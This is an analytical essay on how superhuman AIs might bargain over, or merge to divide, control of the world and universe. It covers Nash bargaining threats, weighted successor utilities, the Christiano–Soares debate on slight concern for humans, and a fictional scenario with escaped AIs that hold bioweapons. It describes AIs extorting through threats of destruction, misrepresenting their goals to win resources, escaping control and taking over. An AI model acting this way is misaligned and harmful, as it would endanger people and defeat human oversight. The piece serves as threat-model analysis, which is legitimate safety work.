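Because the Nash solution depends on the disagreement point, a side can improve its terms by making disagreement worse for the other. Suppose a weak AI has 5% of the power, both AIs value resources in proportion to their quantity, and a war would destroy nothing. The weak AI can then expect 5% of the resources with or without a deal. If it could destroy half of everything before it lost, the no-deal values would fall to 2.5% for the weak AI and 47.5% for the strong one. The Nash solution gives each side its no-deal value plus half of what the deal saves, so the weak AI gets 2.5% plus 25%, or 27.5%.

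The threat works only if the other side believes it. Carrying out a threat that has already failed gains the weak AI nothing, so it would have to commit in advance to doing so. The other side could commit to ignoring threats, and would have good reason to, since giving in encourages every AI to build such weapons. Theorists have no agreed way to separate ordinary bargaining over a disagreement point from extortion.

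An AI that cared about humans would be at a disadvantage in a contest of threats. Its opponents could threaten to wreck the Earth, but it couldn't do the same without threatening what it valued most.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario from 2026, describes a deal among three AIs. Elara-3, an American AI, shares its developers' goals. Agent-4, which has escaped from another American company, and Deep-2, a Chinese AI, have goals of their own. These two have built up conventional and biological weapons, but they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They offer to leave the Earth to Elara-3 if it will share the rest of the universe with them. The three agree to give Deep-2 50% of space, Agent-4 25% and Elara-3 25%.

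In the story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out war, so they know they are asking for more than their power warrants. Elara-3 accepts because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and prefers a smaller, certain share to the risk of losing everything. In Forethought's model, a side with a 90% chance of winning would give up at most 60% of the resources to avoid the gamble. Elara-3 gives up 75% of space, so risk aversion of that strength could explain the deal only in combination with the wish to avoid deaths or the value of keeping the Earth. Agent-4 and Deep-2 do divide their own share by power. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

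The scenario is an illustration, not evidence, because its writers chose the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project comments that the events seem a bit too fast and too optimistic to him, and that the United States might have just kept racing and won everything. The scenario also differs from the case of a weak AI that cares about humans, because here that AI is on the stronger side, and its concern for humans leads it to accept less in the bargain.

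### When fixed weights fail

Suppose a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI want a successor that divides the universe 60–40, and each values its product in proportion to the resources that go into it. No fixed weights on the two goals will reliably produce that division. If paperclips have the larger weight, even 0.51, each unit of resources adds more to the weighted total as paperclips, so the successor makes only paperclips. If both weights are exactly 0.50, every division gives the same total, and the successor has no reason to choose 60–40 over any other.

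In a harder case Dai described, a paperclip AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and a staple AI has the same utility function for staples. They can't both succeed. With equal weights, their successor would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, however small the difference. The AI with the less likely goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be able to agree only on a successor that broke the standard rules of rational choice.

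The usual reply is that the AIs can randomise before they build the successor. They agree on the odds, use a random device that both trust, and give the winner's utility function all the weight. With odds of 60–40, each AI has the same chance of total victory as in Alexander's war, without the destruction. The successor is then an ordinary maximiser with an ordinary goal, and the AIs have bargained over probabilities instead of weights. They would have to hand over their resources before the draw, because the loser would have a strong reason to back out afterwards.

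A lottery answers the mathematical objection, but it could be bad for a weak AI. If an AI that wants to protect people has a 5% chance of winning, there is a 95% chance that the people get nothing. The AI would probably prefer a small guaranteed share. Its partner would lose nothing by agreeing if it valued resources in proportion to their amount, since 95% of the universe for certain would then be worth the same as a 95% chance of all of it. The two AIs could write the guarantee into their successor's goal as a limit on what it may take.

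Fixed weights also fail when the AIs disagree about facts. In an example from Desai and colleagues, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives everything to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer the second policy, although one of them will get no cake.

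Two AIs that merge while disagreeing about what will happen have in effect made a bet. A Pareto optimal machine settles it by multiplying each party's weight, after each observation, by the probability that the party had given to that observation. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derived an earlier form of this rule. A weak AI that started with a weight of 0.10 could rise to 0.50 after one event that it had thought 90% likely and its partner had thought 10% likely. If the event did not happen, its weight would fall to about 0.01. AIs that had pooled all their evidence might disagree about little, and their weights would then stay much the same.

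### A weight is not a share of resources

Fixing the weights does not determine how much each AI will get. Suppose two AIs with weights of 0.60 and 0.40 merge into a successor that has one resource to divide between their goals. The successor gives each unit to the goal with the larger weighted gain. The split depends on how each AI's utility rises with its share, and the three cases below show how widely it can vary.

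In the first case, both utilities are linear, so a share of x has a value of x. Each unit is worth 0.60 if it goes to the first AI and 0.40 if it goes to the second, so the first AI gets everything and the second gets nothing, despite its weight of 0.40.

In the second case, both utilities are logarithmic, scaled to equal 0 for a ten-thousandth of the resource and 1 for all of it. Each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, so the successor splits the resource 60–40, giving 40% to the AI whose weight is 0.40.

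In the third case, a millionth of the resource fully satisfies the second AI, while the first AI's utility is linear in the resource. Giving that millionth to the second AI adds the second AI's whole weight to U and lowers the first AI's utility by a millionth of its maximum. The successor will do this if the second AI's weight is above about one millionth.

| Weight of the second AI | Both linear | Both logarithmic | Second satisfied by a millionth |
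|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Everything | 60% | A millionth, fully satisfied |
| 0.40 | Nothing | 40% | A millionth, fully satisfied |
| 0.10 | Nothing | 10% | A millionth, fully satisfied |
| 0.001 | Nothing | 0.1% | A millionth, fully satisfied |

Only the middle case works like a division of ministries, with each goal's share always proportional to its weight. Tomasik weights his two maximisers' goals 2 to 1 and interprets the sum as two-thirds of the resources for paperclips and one-third for staples. That is right if both have logarithmic utilities, but if both are linear, maximising the sum would produce only paperclips.

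The share of the resource an AI gets from a given weight also depends on its partner. A linear AI with a weight of 0.40 would get 84% of the resource from a logarithmic partner, because that partner loses little utility until it has almost nothing left. A logarithmic AI with the same weight would get only 7% from a linear partner.

An AI could exploit this by misrepresenting its goals. Suppose the linear AI that gets nothing for its weight of 0.40 convinced its partner that 65% of the resource would satisfy it completely. Each unit up to that point would then seem to add 0.40 / 0.65, or about 0.62, to U. That is more than the 0.60 the unit would add if it went to the partner, so the AI would get 65%. Lying would be harder if the AIs could read each other's goals, but an AI might still rewrite its own goals before the talks began. The choice of scale is therefore part of the bargain, and two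 AIs that had agreed on weights of 0.60 and 0.40 might still have most of their disagreement to settle.

Developers might influence which case applies. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that AI companies consider training AIs to prefer a safe modest gain to a gamble on a large one, as an AI with logarithmic utility does. The paper's reason is that a misaligned AI with this preference would often accept a likely modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion with a low chance of success. If such training worked, fewer of the AIs that might merge would have linear utilities.

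### Slight concern inside an AI

Concern for humans might be only a small part of an AI's goals. Suppose one AI has a weight of 0.10 in the merger and gives humans 1% of its concern, while the others give them none. Human welfare then has a weight of 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1%. In general, if c is the fraction of an AI's utility function that concerns humans, the merged weight is

w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

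A small-party bonus can raise the weight on human welfare only by raising w. If the bonus raised w from 10% to 17%, as estimated for cabinets, the weight on human welfare would rise from 0.1% to 0.17%. If every AI has the same 1% concern for human welfare, that weight stays at 1% with or without a bonus, as in the earlier example of two strong AIs.

Slight concern for humans in a strong AI can matter as much as greater concern in a weak one. If an AI with 90% of the weight gave humans 0.1% of its concern, it would contribute 0.09%, nearly as much as the 0.1% contributed by an AI with 10% of the weight that gave them 1%. People hoping to influence the outcome could therefore gain more from a small change in the strongest AI's goals than from a better bargaining position for the weakest.

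Whether the rise from 0.1% to 0.17% matters depends on which of the three cases holds. If all the utilities are linear, humans get nothing at either weight. If they are logarithmic, humans get 0.17% of the resources instead of 0.1%. If a millionth of the resources is enough to give humans everything the AI wants for them, either weight is more than enough. In that last case, the rise would matter only if satisfying the AI's concern actually took between 0.1% and 0.17% of everything the successor could have.

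If one AI's goal is for people to be free and another's is for them to be calm, these concerns are separate terms in U and can't simply be added together. The successor might satisfy both with few resources on different planets, but there is only one existing human population, and the two terms could require treating that population differently.

### Whether a tiny weight would be enough

Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, who both work on AI safety, have argued about whether humanity would be saved if a single AI that had taken over cared very slightly about humans. The same question applies to a small weight in a merged utility function.

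Christiano objects to the claim that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use their atoms for something else. People care a little about what weaker creatures want, even cows, and he thinks an AI might too. It would control such vast resources that it could satisfy even a very slight preference of this kind with a tiny fraction of them. If it were willing to use a billionth of its resources this way, he doesn't think humans would have to die at all. He still gives an AI takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, partly because an AI might kill them during the struggle for control or have other preferences about humans that outweighed its kindness.

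Soares agrees that if an AI would spend even a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thinks there are so many ways to care about weak agents that an AI would be unlikely to care in the way people need. It might grant people's wishes literally, in which case only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. Or it might care about something close to human welfare and find a use for the same resources that served that goal better. Soares thinks that people who met a young alien species would be more likely to teach it the meaning of friendship than to give it what it wanted.

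Christiano replies that this makes the target sound narrower than it is. Someone who wants to help a creature will usually try something else if they see that it hates the proposed help. An AI could notice that humans do not want to die without having a complete theory of what they would want after ideal reflection. Soares answers that a greater danger than any single hated intervention is a series of steps that people accept one at a time, but that leads somewhere they would have rejected at the start. The exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI would change existing people to suit itself instead of killing them.

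The two therefore roughly agree that a good outcome for existing people would take few resources. Tomasik similarly says that the survival of people now on Earth should take very little on a cosmic scale. This supports the third utility case, in which a weight of one millionth is enough, but only for an AI that is not in a hurry. Christiano accepts a rough estimate that sparing the Earth's environment would delay an AI's expansion into space by about a month. If the merged AI lost 1.5% of the value of everything for each year of delay, it would lose about 0.125% in a month. A weight of 0.1% would then be too small to save the Earth, and one millionth would be far too small, but 0.17% would be enough.

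More weight on human welfare doesn't answer Soares's objection, because a successor with the wrong idea of human welfare would pursue that idea harder. A merger might still help if one weak AI understood what people wanted and cared about it. Its utility function would add to U a good definition of human welfare, which the stronger AIs' vague concern lacked. Even a small weight on that definition could then do humans more good than a large weight on a wrong one.

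### Leaving a government and leaving a merger

A party can leave a coalition, but AIs that merge completely can't leave the successor because they no longer exist separately. The option to leave also matters less if the successor really maximises U, because it then has no reason to change the weights and would normally resist anyone who tried.

This permanence can protect a weak AI, especially one that expects to fall further behind. Forethought notes that if two powers renegotiate a fixed-term agreement after one has grown stronger, the new terms will reflect its strength. In Forethought's model, the two sides' combined gain from a deal falls from 98% of all resources at even odds to 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and to 9% when it has a 99% chance. If the sides always split this gain the same way, the weaker one would want to settle early and the stronger one would have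 reason to wait. The weaker side might have to offer a larger share of the gain to get an early deal.

But any mistakes in a permanent agreement would also be permanent. In the AI Futures scenario, three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce their division of space, and even they are not entirely confident that they have built the agreement into its goals. Unlike a coalition party with a bad agreement, a weak AI could do nothing about a bad definition of human welfare in U after the merger, and it might no longer exist to notice the problem.

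The handover is the most dangerous time for the weak AI. The AIs could build the successor in a place that both can monitor, move their resources across gradually and shut themselves down at the end. If the weak AI transferred its resources first, the strong one could keep its own. If both moved the same fraction at each step, the strong AI would still have far more in reserve at every point, and the successor would have to become strong enough to enforce the deal before the strong AI was tempted to use that reserve to defect.

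AIs could also choose something between a coalition and a full merger. Forethought discusses deals in which two powers grow in step and retaliate against small violations, build AI systems that punish their own side for cheating, or create a joint enforcer stronger than either. The AIs could also agree to review the terms later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

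In the story, Consensus-1 is a joint enforcer that takes a lot of hardware and time to set up. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the AIs expect to need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. Until the first of these are ready, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI. The original AIs survive, so each could in principle abandon the deal, but they would have little chance of succeeding after Consensus-1 takes over.

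Survival alone would not protect a weak AI the way votes protect a small coalition party. A weak AI that kept its own resources could leave an agreement, but its partners would have reason to care only if they still needed something from it or it could still harm them.
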